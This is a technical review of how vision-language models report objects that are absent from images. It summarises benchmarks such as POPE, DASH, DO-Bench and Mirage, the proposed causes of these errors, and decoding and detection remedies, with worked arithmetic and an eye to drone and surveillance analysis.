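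For the picture of the dog, the bench and the bicycle, the random version might include a question about a toaster. The popular version might include one about a person, and the adversarial version one about a car, because cars and bicycles often appear together. If the model answers no for the toaster and the person but yes for the car, it makes no errors on the random and popular versions but fails the only absent-object question in the adversarial version. Anyone who reports a POPE score therefore needs to name the version used.

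POPE is now so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones. *DASH* found that the models it tested correctly answered no to an average of 96% of POPE's questions about absent objects. Some of the remaining apparent errors come from mistakes in COCO's annotations. *DASH* examined 137 cases in which PaliGemma, a small open model, had answered yes although the object was absent according to those annotations. The object was visible in 25.5% of these pictures and its presence was debatable in another 22.6%, so only about half of the cases were clear mistakes by the model. *RePOPE* (2025), by Neuhaus and Hein, who also worked on *DASH*, examines how such annotation errors affect POPE. When models err on only about 4% of the questions, wrong labels can easily determine which model ranks higher.

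### Searching the web for pictures that mislead a model

A fixed set of photographs can reveal only the errors that those photographs provoke. DASH, from the group that made Spurious ImageNet, instead starts with an object and searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that lead a model to report the object when it is absent. The researchers ran the search for 380 object classes, including all 80 from COCO and 100 from ImageNet. They asked each model "Can you see a [object] in this image?" and told it to answer only yes or no.

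The search begins with a language model, which writes 50 short descriptions per object of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of the method uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other version feeds them to an image generator and adjusts the generator's input until the resulting picture fools the VLM. The adjustment minimises this quantity:

L = −log p − log(1 − q)

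Here p is the probability that the VLM answers yes, and q is the confidence of OWLv2, a separate object detector, that the object is in the picture. The second term keeps the generator from drawing the object. If a picture without the object has p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, L is about 0.16. If the generator draws the object, p might rise to 0.99 and q to 0.9, which gives a much worse L of about 2.3.

The generated pictures serve only as queries. For each query, software retrieves the 20 most similar real images, for a total of 1,000 per object. It discards any image in which OWLv2 gives the object a confidence of 0.1 or more. Of the rest, it keeps those for which the VLM still answers yes. It then retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept, removes near-duplicates, and repeats both checks. Only a systematic mistake will produce many hits at this stage. Finally, the software clusters similar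 images.

The researchers ran the search on PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, another open model, and found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images in total. Many clusters have an obvious explanation. Sheet music led PaliGemma to report a cello, and bare mountainsides led it to report a ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. Other clusters are hard to guess, so a developer who tests only the confusions that come to mind will miss them. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because jewellers sell "leopard beads". One LLaVA-NeXT model reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, orange leaves, bare feet and a park bench. Adjusting the generated pictures to the particular VLM uncovered more of these odd cases than text queries did.

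Because the pipeline works without human labels, the researchers checked a sample of 10 PaliGemma images for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images, and 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a close-up of a flat surface that might be a coffee table. This error rate is lower than the suspected rate for POPE above, but across 950,000 images even 5% would be tens of thousands of wrong labels.

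The search keeps only images that fool the model, so the number of images does not measure how often a model errs. Testing other models on the same images is more informative. For each model, the first column of figures below gives the share of images found with other models that also fooled it. The second gives the share of objects present in ordinary test photographs that the model reported.

| Model | Misled by images found with other models | Reports objects that are present |
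|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP image encoder | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP image encoder | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL | 11% | 80% |

The three LLaVA-NeXT models differ only in their language model, and the two Prismatic models only in their image encoder, so both components affect the error rate. Some of the difference reflects a general tendency to answer yes. The SigLIP version of Prismatic reports fewer absent objects than the CLIP version but also misses more real ones. Qwen2-VL does better on both measures than most of the others, so a model can have a low error rate without missing more real objects. Its larger version is ten times the size of the smaller one but hardly more reliable. The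 lowest error rates are probably too high, because 5% of the images do contain the object, and answering yes to those is correct.

The wording of the question usually mattered little. Across 11 phrasings, the two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered yes to about 80% of the images that had originally fooled them. PaliGemma's rate averaged 72% but fell to 31% for "Is [object] in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. A small change in wording can remove many of a model's errors if its developers trained it on similar wording, but an operator could learn this only by testing the model.

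The researchers also built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an absent object. They kept an image only if two people agreed that the object was absent, which left 1,341 images for 70 objects. They then added about as many images that do contain the objects. PaliGemma 2 falsely reported an object in 59% of the images without it, compared with under 3% on POPE. Ovis2 did so in 55%, LLaVA-OneVision in 40% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 23%. The images were chosen to be difficult, so these rates are no more typical of ordinary use than the POPE rates. But the gap shows that a model with a good POPE score can still often report objects that are absent.

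Fine-tuning PaliGemma on misleading images raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56%, little better than chance, to 68%. The researchers used 200 misleading images and 400 genuine ones per object, none of them from DASH-B. The model lost about one percentage point on POPE and on general questions about pictures, and its captions became slightly worse. Object detectors gained more from similar training, as the previous section describes, but the researchers present this as a first trial and suggest including such images in a model's ordinary training.

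### Removed objects and objects that the scene suggests

*MissingBench-Verified* removed parts of objects from photographs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed whole objects and asked VLMs whether the objects were still there. The models often answered yes. The researchers designed the test because earlier ones often asked about objects with little connection to the picture, such as a toaster in a street scene, which a model can rule out without examining the image closely. They attribute the errors to too little training in judging that something is absent.

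Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, measured how much the choice of object affects models' answers. They asked 1,000 questions about objects present in COCO photographs and 1,000 about absent ones. To choose an absent object, they found another photograph that closely resembled the test picture and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to rank the object classes missing from the test picture. For a baseball field without a ball, this method produced a question about a sports ball, and GPT-4o answered that one was there. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%.

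One comparison tested models on randomly chosen absent objects and then on absent objects that CLIP had ranked as plausible. The table's figures for absent objects are false-positive rates, calculated from the published share of correct "no" answers.

| Model | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Random present object reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 14.5% | 47.0% | 95.5% |
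| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 28.4% | 85.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 11.3% | 32.6% | 88.1% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% | 67.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% | 80.9% |

All five models reported absent objects more often when the scene suggested them. GPT-4o's rate roughly doubled, and InternVL3's rose about eightfold. Analysts are also likely to ask about objects that fit the scene, such as a rocket launcher on a farm track near a front line.

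A model can achieve a low false-positive rate by answering no to nearly every question. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question in the main test, so it had no false positives but missed every object that was present. Qwen2.5-VL-7B falsely reported only 9% of the absent objects but missed 48% of the present ones. Li and colleagues had chosen the present objects to be unexpected in their surroundings, and an analyst may care most about such objects, for example a military vehicle in a civilian car park. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently help.

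### Several pictures at once

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, by Min, Kim and colleagues, suggests that it is a bad idea to give a model many pictures in one request, as an operator might want to do with surveillance pictures of the same place. The benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 multiple-choice questions about sets of photographs, covering whether objects exist, how many there are, what they look like and where they are. Min and colleagues tested 29 models on it.

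On average, the models correctly answered 62% of easy questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy fell to 52% when the scenes suggested an absent object, to about the same level when the real object was small or partly hidden, and to 30% with eight pictures. GPT-5 did much better, but its accuracy also fell, from 91% on the easy questions to 89% with misleading scenes, 78% with small or partly hidden objects and 55% with eight pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, 82%, 81% and 56% on the same tests. The errors include missed objects and wrong choices among pictures as well as invented objects.

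Min and colleagues also compared two ways of asking about the same pictures: asking whether any of them contained the object, or asking about each one separately and combining the answers. Every model did better with separate questions. This is a little surprising, because separate questions give false positives more chances to accumulate. If a model has a 5% chance of falsely reporting the object in each picture and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in eight pictures is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Mixing up the pictures evidently caused more errors than answering only once prevented. With separate questions, the operator also knows which picture supposedly contains the object, so a person can check it.

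### Questions that press for an answer

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how leading statements affect a model's answers when the picture stays the same. For example, an officer who has received a report of a launcher may write "I'm certain there's a launcher here. Can you see it?" The aim was to attribute each error either to what the model could make out in the picture or to the text around the question.

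The test uses 124 generated indoor and outdoor scenes. Each contains an object that is unusual for the setting and lacks a typical one that was removed with an image editor. Models answer questions about both objects, first in neutral form and then after statements that contradict the picture and begin with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". They also answer the neutral question about the unusual object for two closer crops, which brings the total to 1,240 questions. If a model overlooks the object in the full scene but finds it in a crop, the problem was probably one of perception. If it changes a correct answer when the user sounds more certain, the text must be responsible, because the pixels are identical.

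The researchers scored each model's resistance to misleading statements, with 100 meaning no errors at any level of pressure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91, GPT-5.2 scored 85 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81. The open models scored much lower, from 8 to 66. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the InternVL2.5 family, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 66 and the 78-billion-parameter version scored 64.

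This score combines invented objects with missed ones, and a model can do well on one but poorly on the other. The false-positive rate for removed objects, calculated roughly from the published accuracy, precision and recall, is about 4% for GPT-5.2, 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 62% for the older LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Gemini still had the best overall score because it missed few of the unusual objects. For a system that alerts armed police, GPT-5.2's pattern of errors might be preferable despite its lower score.

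Artificial scenes and image editing could distort such a test, for instance if editing leaves traces that lead a model to report the object. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between visible editing traces and false reports, and they saw the same trends when they repeated the test on 50 real photographs. The effect of misleading statements is therefore less likely to be an artefact of generated pictures, but the rates come from a small set of scenes.

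*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that demand an answer rather than prompts that contain false statements. Its benchmark, Ghost-100, consists of 800 artificial images, each with five prompts that range from a neutral question to a coercive demand for an answer. In six of the eight categories, the prompts ask the model to read text or a time that the image does not legibly show. In the other two, they ask about an absent object, which is implied by the scene in one category and by a person's posture or action in the other.

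Results were most encouraging in the last category, which resembles the Kenwood case if the student's hand movement did cause the false alarm. Several of the nine open models that Jiang and colleagues tested invented almost no objects at any level of pressure from the prompt. The same models readily invented text and times, and at the highest pressure most models made up a time for nearly every unreadable clock or display. An operator who demands the number on a blurred vehicle may therefore be more likely to get a false answer than one who demands to know whether a vehicle is there. Some models, though, made the most errors at intermediate levels of pressure. The researchers' automated audit found that only 717 of the 800 images strictly met the design rules.

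### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Unlike the tests above, which all supply a picture, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about pictures they had not been given. Its 200 questions cover 20 categories, including X-rays, number plates, crowds and satellite views. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The correct response is that there is no image.

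The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described missing images without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the researchers added a common test instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, counted 98 people in a crowd, and described a satellite view of Central America with Lake Nicaragua and scattered cloud. When asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

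The researchers calculated the rates by using GPT-5 to classify each response. A response counted as a "mirage", their word for a description of an absent image, if it neither mentioned that the image was missing nor expressed uncertainty. This rule would also have counted evasive replies that neither described an image nor mentioned its absence. Such replies are unlikely to explain much of the result, because the quoted examples are so detailed, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

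Asadi and colleagues distinguish ordinary hallucination from describing an image the model never received. A model that reports a launcher in the shadow of a hedge has misinterpreted a shadow that is in the image. A sharper image or a closer crop might correct the answer, and a person can compare it with the picture. A better camera cannot help a model that received no image, perhaps because an upload failed or software dropped the attachment. Its answer looks normal, so the fault is easy to miss. A person checking the answer may have the real picture on screen and assume that the model is describing it, and a generic description such as "several vehicles near a building" may happen to fit.

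This failure is also easier to prevent. Ordinary software can confirm that an image file reached the model before anyone uses the answer. A system can also submit the same question with and without the image, and flag the answer as suspect if it does not change. Models detected missing images more often in chat applications than through programming interfaces. But when the researchers added a line stating that there was one attachment, the models described missing images about as often in both settings. Automated systems often send such a line with each request, so a military or police system that passes images between programs may be more prone to this failure than a person typing into a chat window.

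The experiment also casts doubt on high scores in general tests of image understanding. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six such benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Either the questions and answer choices contained enough clues to answer without the images, or the models had been trained on similar material. A small text-only model trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark scored more than ten percentage points above the average radiologist on benchmark questions that were not in its training data.

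The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This filter overstates the problem somewhat because it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed at random among five answer choices, at least one would be right on about half of the questions. The result for withheld images does not depend on the filter, and a buyer can check for the problem simply by rerunning the vendor's test without the images.

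### Overhead images and the newest models

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model invents objects in aerial, satellite or surveillance images. POPE and ORIC use everyday COCO photographs, MIOH uses similar collections, and DO-Bench and Ghost-100 use generated scenes. *Mirage* includes a question about a satellite image but doesn't supply the image. The error rates above therefore can't be applied to a drone feed, even roughly.

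Overhead images may be harder for these models because vehicles in them are often small, and small objects caused trouble even in ordinary photographs. In ORIC, GPT-4o found 87% of the large objects and 78% of the small ones, while InternVL3 found 86% and 64%. These figures measure missed objects and don't show whether models invent more objects in overhead images. The surroundings in overhead scenes can also be misleading, since wheel tracks and earth banks may surround either a launcher or a farm store.

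The DASH method could help fill this gap. It needs a list of objects, a large pool of images and a detector to exclude pictures that do contain the object. A military user could supply a list of weapons and an archive of drone images. The detector would be the weak point, because OWLv2 can reliably exclude pictures of launchers only if it recognises launchers from above. People would have to check more than the ten images per object that sufficed for PaliGemma.

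The tests also include no models released in the second half of 2026. The most recent models tested are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all in DO-Bench. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with the older open models, but Asadi and colleagues observed that the newest version of a model could describe missing images more often than its predecessors.

### From a benchmark rate to use in the field

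A benchmark's error rate depends mainly on how its designers chose the questions. In the ORIC comparison, InternVL3 has a false-positive rate of 2% when the absent objects are random and 18% when they are plausible. Neither rate would necessarily hold for an analyst, whose questions would have their own mix of likely and unlikely objects and whose images would range from empty fields to crowded depots. The benchmark figures are more useful for comparing models on the same questions or for finding the conditions in which a model becomes unreliable.

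The share of pictures that contain the object is also artificial, because most of these tests ask about present and absent objects about equally often. In the main ORIC test, GPT-4o reported 80% of the present objects and 29% of the absent ones, so about three in four of its "yes" answers were right. If an analyst asked the same kind of question about 1,000 images and only 10 contained the object, GPT-4o would, at the same rates, report the object correctly in 8 images and falsely in about 284. Fewer than 3% of its "yes" answers would be right. Even at InternVL3's much lower false-report rate for random objects, there would be about 21 false reports for every 8 correct ones.

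Researchers have to decide what counts as a claim that an object is present. A test that allows only yes or no leaves no room for an uncertain answer. A free-text answer may state that a shape "could be a launcher under a tarpaulin", which a strict scorer would count as a false report and a lenient one would not. A commander might read it either way. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to extract a yes or no and used GPT-4o for the rest, while Asadi and colleagues counted a response as a mirage only if it expressed no uncertainty.

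The way a test scores invalid replies can change its result considerably. When *DASH* tested GPT-4o-mini on POPE, the model gave a valid yes or no for only 77.5% of the images. Among those valid answers, it correctly rejected 92.7% of the absent objects. If questions about absent objects drew invalid replies at the same rate, counting those replies as errors would lower the figure to about 72%, and counting them as correct would raise it to about 94%.

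## Experiments on why vision-language models report absent objects, and on remedies

When a VLM reports a rocket launcher where there is only the shadow of a hedge, the visual encoder may have turned the shadow into numbers that resemble a launcher's, or the language model may have written "launcher" because the word suited the sentence. Researchers have proposed five main causes of such errors: objects that often appear together in training data, the language model's bias toward words that are likely given the preceding text, weak visual features, a loss of attention to the image during long answers, and training that rewards answering yes. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. The cause matters because a remedy aimed at the language model can't restore detail that the encoder has lost.

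### Objects that often appear together

A model trained on many pictures of taxis with luggage may learn to mention a suitcase whenever it describes a taxi. In an example from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, added objects such as a suitcase and a truck to its description of a taxi.

Their POPE results are more informative than the example. LLaVA-1.5's recall was about 73% on all three versions of the test. Its false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, was 6% on the random version, 9% on the popular one and 15% on the adversarial one, where the absent objects are ones that often accompany those in the picture. This fits the co-occurrence explanation. However, POPE's pairs come from COCO's annotations rather than from LLaVA's training data, and a plausible object may be harder to rule out. Training the same model twice,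 once with the usual pairs of objects and once with the pairs broken up, would be a cleaner experiment.

### The language model's expectations

Ren and colleagues gave a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model gave the number of dwarfs as seven, and it produced the same word when it had no picture.

To measure this effect across POPE, they computed the model's next-word probabilities twice, once with the picture and question (p) and once with only the question (q). They compared the two using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all words, which is zero when the picture doesn't change the probabilities. It averaged 1.20 for questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 for those it got wrong, so the picture had less influence on the wrong answers. The divergence doesn't show whether this happened because the text overpowered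 clear visual evidence or because the visual evidence was weak to begin with.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, a study from October 2026, tests each invented object separately. The researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one, kept the caption, and checked whether the model would still produce the same object at the same point. If it did, they classed the invention as language-based. The other inventions depended on the picture, and the researchers attribute most of these to visual problems such as ambiguous features. Both kinds occurred, so language expectations cause some inventions but not all.

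### What the visual encoder's features show

Ren and colleagues conclude that the language side is mainly responsible, partly because of a test of LLaVA-1.5's visual encoder, which comes from CLIP. They took the questions LLaVA got wrong on the random version of POPE and turned each into a phrase such as "A photo of an elephant". CLIP converted the phrase and the picture into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists determined whether the object counted as present. This check gave the right answer for 83% of these questions, with a precision of 84% and a recall of 98%. The researchers take this as evidence that the encoder can detect whether an object is present even when LLaVA answers wrongly.

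However, the published figures give little reason to think that the encoder had registered the absence of the objects LLaVA invented. The failed cases include both missed and invented objects, and the precision and recall imply that about 82 of every 100 were missed and 18 were invented. A check that always answered "present" would therefore have scored 82%, almost as well as CLIP. CLIP's check answered "present" in about 96 of every 100 cases and correctly rejected only about 3 of the 18 invented objects. A different cut-off might have separated the cases better.

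Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the language side in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered yes and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside each layer of the language model whether the object was in the image. The probe could do this from the eighth layer onwards, while the false "yes" had formed by the twelfth. Some information about the object's absence had evidently reached the language model without determining its answer. But a probe trained on the correct answers can find patterns that the model doesn't use, and this one may partly have learned which objects POPE tends to ask about when they are absent.

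Other experiments suggest that the encoder contributes to the problem. In the *DASH* tests, changing only the encoder of a Prismatic model changed how often it reported absent objects. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave uncertain answers, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, enlarged parts of the picture that had carried little weight in those answers and asked the model about them again. The model's accuracy on adversarial POPE rose by 4.7 percentage points. If a closer view corrects an answer, the original features probably lacked detail. However, the method also involves extra questions and fixed rules for revising the answer, so the enlargement may not account for the whole gain. The researchers also tested only one model.

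### Attention to the image in long answers

When a language model computes its next word, an operation called attention sets how much weight each patch of the image and each earlier word gets. The weight on the image tends to fall as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear late in captions. Ren and colleagues also found that the image's influence on LLaVA-1.5's next word, measured by the same divergence, fell from 1.36 at the first word to 0.42 at the thirteenth. An obvious explanation is that the model gradually stops using the image and relies on its expectations instead.

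Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show that low image attention is weaker evidence that an object is invented than averages suggest. In captions for 5,000 COCO pictures, LLaVA-1.5 attended to the image more, on average, when naming real objects than when naming invented ones. But among objects at the same position in a caption, it mostly attended to the image as much or more for the invented ones.

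A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose real objects have an attention score of 10 early in a caption and 4 late, while invented objects have 11 and 5. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, real objects average 8.8 and invented ones 6.2. Invented objects score higher at each position but lower overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Repetition also distorts the average, because captions repeat real objects more often and later mentions have less image attention than first ones.

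When models in the October study were asked to start with the smallest or least obvious objects, invented objects appeared much earlier in the captions. This suggests that invented objects usually come late partly because models leave small, difficult objects until the end, and not only because the answer has become long.

### Training that rewards answering yes

If most questions in a model's training data concern objects that are present, answering yes lowers the loss even when the model has learned little about the object. A model that has picked up this habit should answer yes to more than half of the questions on POPE, where yes is correct for exactly half. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to only 39% of the questions on random POPE with COCO pictures, but to 54% on the adversarial version with pictures from GQA, another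 collection of photographs. On most parts of the benchmark, the models answered yes less than half the time. A habit of answering yes therefore can't explain most of these models' false reports, though it might explain those of other models.

The most direct test of this cause would vary the share of "no" answers in training and keep everything else the same. Fine-tuning on negative examples is fairly close to this test. In the *DASH* trial, it made PaliGemma more accurate on difficult images and lowered its accuracy on POPE only slightly. Accuracy combines questions about present and absent objects, so the trial doesn't show how much recall the model lost, but the small change on POPE suggests that the model did not simply learn to answer "no".

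### Contrastive decoding

Retraining is expensive, so many researchers try to correct a model while it writes. The best-known method, contrastive decoding, assumes that a model will rely on its language expectations if the picture is spoiled, and that subtracting those expectations will leave what the picture supports. At each word, it works as follows:

1. The model computes raw scores for all possible next words from the real picture.
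2. It computes them again from a spoiled input, such as the same picture covered in noise.
3. Software combines the two scores for each word w:

   z_new(w) = (1 + α)·z_real(w) − α·z_spoiled(w)

Here α sets the strength of the correction and is often 1. The softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next word.

Suppose a picture shows a tractor, and the model has to complete "Beside the barn stands a". With the real picture, "launcher" scores 2.2 and "tractor" scores 2.0, which gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%. With the noisy picture, "launcher" still scores 2.0, but "tractor" drops to 0.5. At α = 1, the new scores are 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 for "launcher" and 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "tractor", which raises the probability of "tractor" to 75%.

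The method can also turn a correct answer into a false report. Suppose a model is asked whether a launcher is present and correctly scores "no" higher, at 1.5 against 1.0 for "yes". If noise hides almost everything in the picture, the gap may widen, say to 2.0 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The new scores are then 2 × 1.5 − 2.0 = 1.0 for "no" and 2 × 1.0 − 0 = 2.0 for "yes", so the model reports a launcher that isn't there.

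Yin and colleagues found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5, which mostly answered no when given spoiled inputs, so the subtraction pushed its answers towards yes. The table shows the effect of the version that adds noise to the picture. The recall and false-positive rates follow from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

| POPE version and method | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
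| COCO random, ordinary | 87.1% | 76% | 2% |
| COCO random, contrastive | 88.6% | 85% | 8% |
| GQA adversarial, ordinary | 80.9% | 85% | 23% |
| GQA adversarial, contrastive | 78.0% | 91% | 35% |

On the COCO pictures, a method meant to keep models from reporting absent objects improved LLaVA's accuracy but raised its false-positive rate from 2% to 8%. Accuracy improved because the model had been answering no too often. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question.

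Ren and colleagues use the same formula but with no picture instead of a noisy one. Their fuller version also strengthens the correction when the picture has little effect on the word probabilities. The table gives their results on random POPE with COCO pictures, with false-positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | False-positive rate: before / after | Recall: before / after |
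|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.2% / 2.1% | 72.8% / 76.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 6.9% / 3.3% | 73.5% / 80.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 3.3% / 3.5% | 72.8% / 79.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 17.8% / 2.9% | 79.2% / 74.2% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.5% / 4.4% | 76.2% / 82.2% |

The smaller InstructBLIP was the only model that reported fewer absent objects but missed more of those present. Three of the other models improved on both measures, so their improvement did not come only from answering "no" more often.

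However, the correction also makes random choice behave more like greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, and this simpler effect may explain much of the improvement. In the "before" results, the software chose each answer at random in proportion to its probability. A model that gives "no" a probability of 91% would then still produce a false "yes" 9% of the time, which would never happen with greedy decoding. If the question alone favours neither answer, subtracting its scores at α = 1 just doubles the lead of "no" in score and raises its probability to about 99%.

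Results from the two papers match this explanation closely. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding and no correction had 76% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on random POPE with COCO pictures, the same as NoLan's results after rounding. On adversarial POPE with GQA pictures, greedy decoding reached 80.9% accuracy and NoLan 81.2%. The set-ups may differ in small ways, but a user could apparently get nearly all of NoLan's gain on these two tests by switching to greedy decoding.

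Many contrastive methods also include a rule with much the same effect, which discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 is asked about an absent mobile phone and gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If the fraction is one tenth, the rule removes "yes", so random sampling can only produce "no". When the researchers used this rule without any contrast, it produced nearly all the gains in tests with random sampling.

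Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to captions and to the model's inner workings. If contrastive decoding suppressed invented objects, its correction should push false "yes" answers down more than true ones. They measured how well the size of the push distinguished false from true answers, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The noisy-picture version scored 0.52, and two others scored 0.64 and 0.69. Even the best of these pushed false answers towards "yes" on average, though less strongly than true ones. In captions, the correction raised the scores of invented objects about as often as it lowered them. Replacing the correction with random numbers of similar size left the results unchanged or slightly improved them.

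### Recalibrating attention

Attention-based remedies change the attention weights inside the model instead of its final scores. Each layer has many attention "heads", which compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, assume that most heads focus on the relevant part of the picture and a few attend to the background. For each image patch, their method takes the median strength of the heads' raw attention scores, because a single extreme head can't distort the median much. It then raises the scores of heads that differ from the median, and raises them more where the heads disagree more.

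Suppose five attention heads give a patch scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 0. The median is 4. The last head's score differs from it by more than the standard deviation of the scores, so it gets the full correction. With a strength of 0.5, its score rises by 0.5 × 4, to 2. The softmax then normalizes the head's attention weights, so raising this patch's score lowers the head's weight on the other patches. The method uses absolute values to compute the median, which is questionable because it can make one head attend more to a patch that most heads strongly suppress.

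On LLaVA-1.5, the method cut the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 20.4%, and the share of object mentions that were invented from 15.6% to 4.9%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.4, close to the scores of ordinary LLaVA captions in other studies, so the reduction probably did not come from leaving out most objects. The method needs no second pass through the model, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on LLaVA-1.5 and two other older models. Zohrabi and colleagues warn that altering attention can make captions repetitive or unnatural, which counting objects does not detect.

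### Detecting invented objects from internal signals

HaloProbe leaves the model's behaviour alone and estimates whether each object in a caption is real. It combines two estimates. The first, f, comes from signals inside the model, such as the attention of individual heads and the probabilities of candidate words. The second, g, is the usual share of real objects at that position in a caption and with that number of repetitions. Zohrabi and colleagues train f on data in which real and invented objects are equally common for each combination of position and repetition, so that it can't use those cues as a shortcut. They then combine the estimates using Bayes' rule:

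P(real) = f·g / (f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals give an object a probability of f = 0.4 of being real. If the object comes early in the caption, where 90% of objects are real, the combined probability that it is real is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. If it comes late, where only half are real, the combined probability is 40%, and HaloProbe flags the object as invented.

HaloProbe correctly classified 90% of the objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions as real or invented, but a detector that called every object real would have scored about 84%. The published precision and recall imply that HaloProbe detected about 60% of invented objects and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones.

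The researchers then had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from captions written with greedy decoding.

| Model | Captions with an invented object: before / after | Invented share of object mentions: before / after | F1: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% / 17.6% | 15.2% / 5.2% | 75.1 / 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% / 12.2% | 8.0% / 4.3% | 74.6 / 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% / 16.6% | 8.7% / 5.1% | 74.5 / 75.7 |

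These comparisons are fairer than those between contrastive decoding and random choice, because greedy decoding produced the captions in both cases. The two newer models improved less than LLaVA-1.5 because they had fewer errors to remove. Deleting objects can't increase recall, so recall may have fallen even where the F1 score stayed stable. A rough calculation suggests that it fell by about five points for LLaVA-1.5 and by two points or less for the newer models.

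The October study raises doubts about this kind of detector. It tested seven methods on six open VLMs and compared them with a simple rule that rates an object as more likely to be invented the later it appears in a caption, without using the picture or the model's internal signals. On average, this rule separated real objects from invented ones with an AUC of 0.80, while the best of the seven methods reached 0.81. Position mattered less in some newer models, such as Qwen3-VL, where the rule scored 0.74 and the best method scored 0.79.

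To test whether the methods relied on an object's position in the caption, the researchers deleted the sentences before it, which moved it earlier. They then repeated the test, replacing those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but left the object in much the same place. For two attention-based methods, the change in position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop in suspicion scores. These methods also performed almost as well on LLaVA-1.5 13B's captions when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one, so they made little use of the image. When that model described the smallest objects first, the performance of both methods fell nearly to chance.

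The study did not test HaloProbe, which may share the weakness. In experiments by Zohrabi and colleagues, removing position and repetition hurt performance more than removing any other component. The share of captions that contained an invented object after correction rose from 19% to 36%, averaged over three ways of using HaloProbe. An analyst who asks a model to list small or partly hidden vehicles first would disrupt this cue, and position does not help with a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question.

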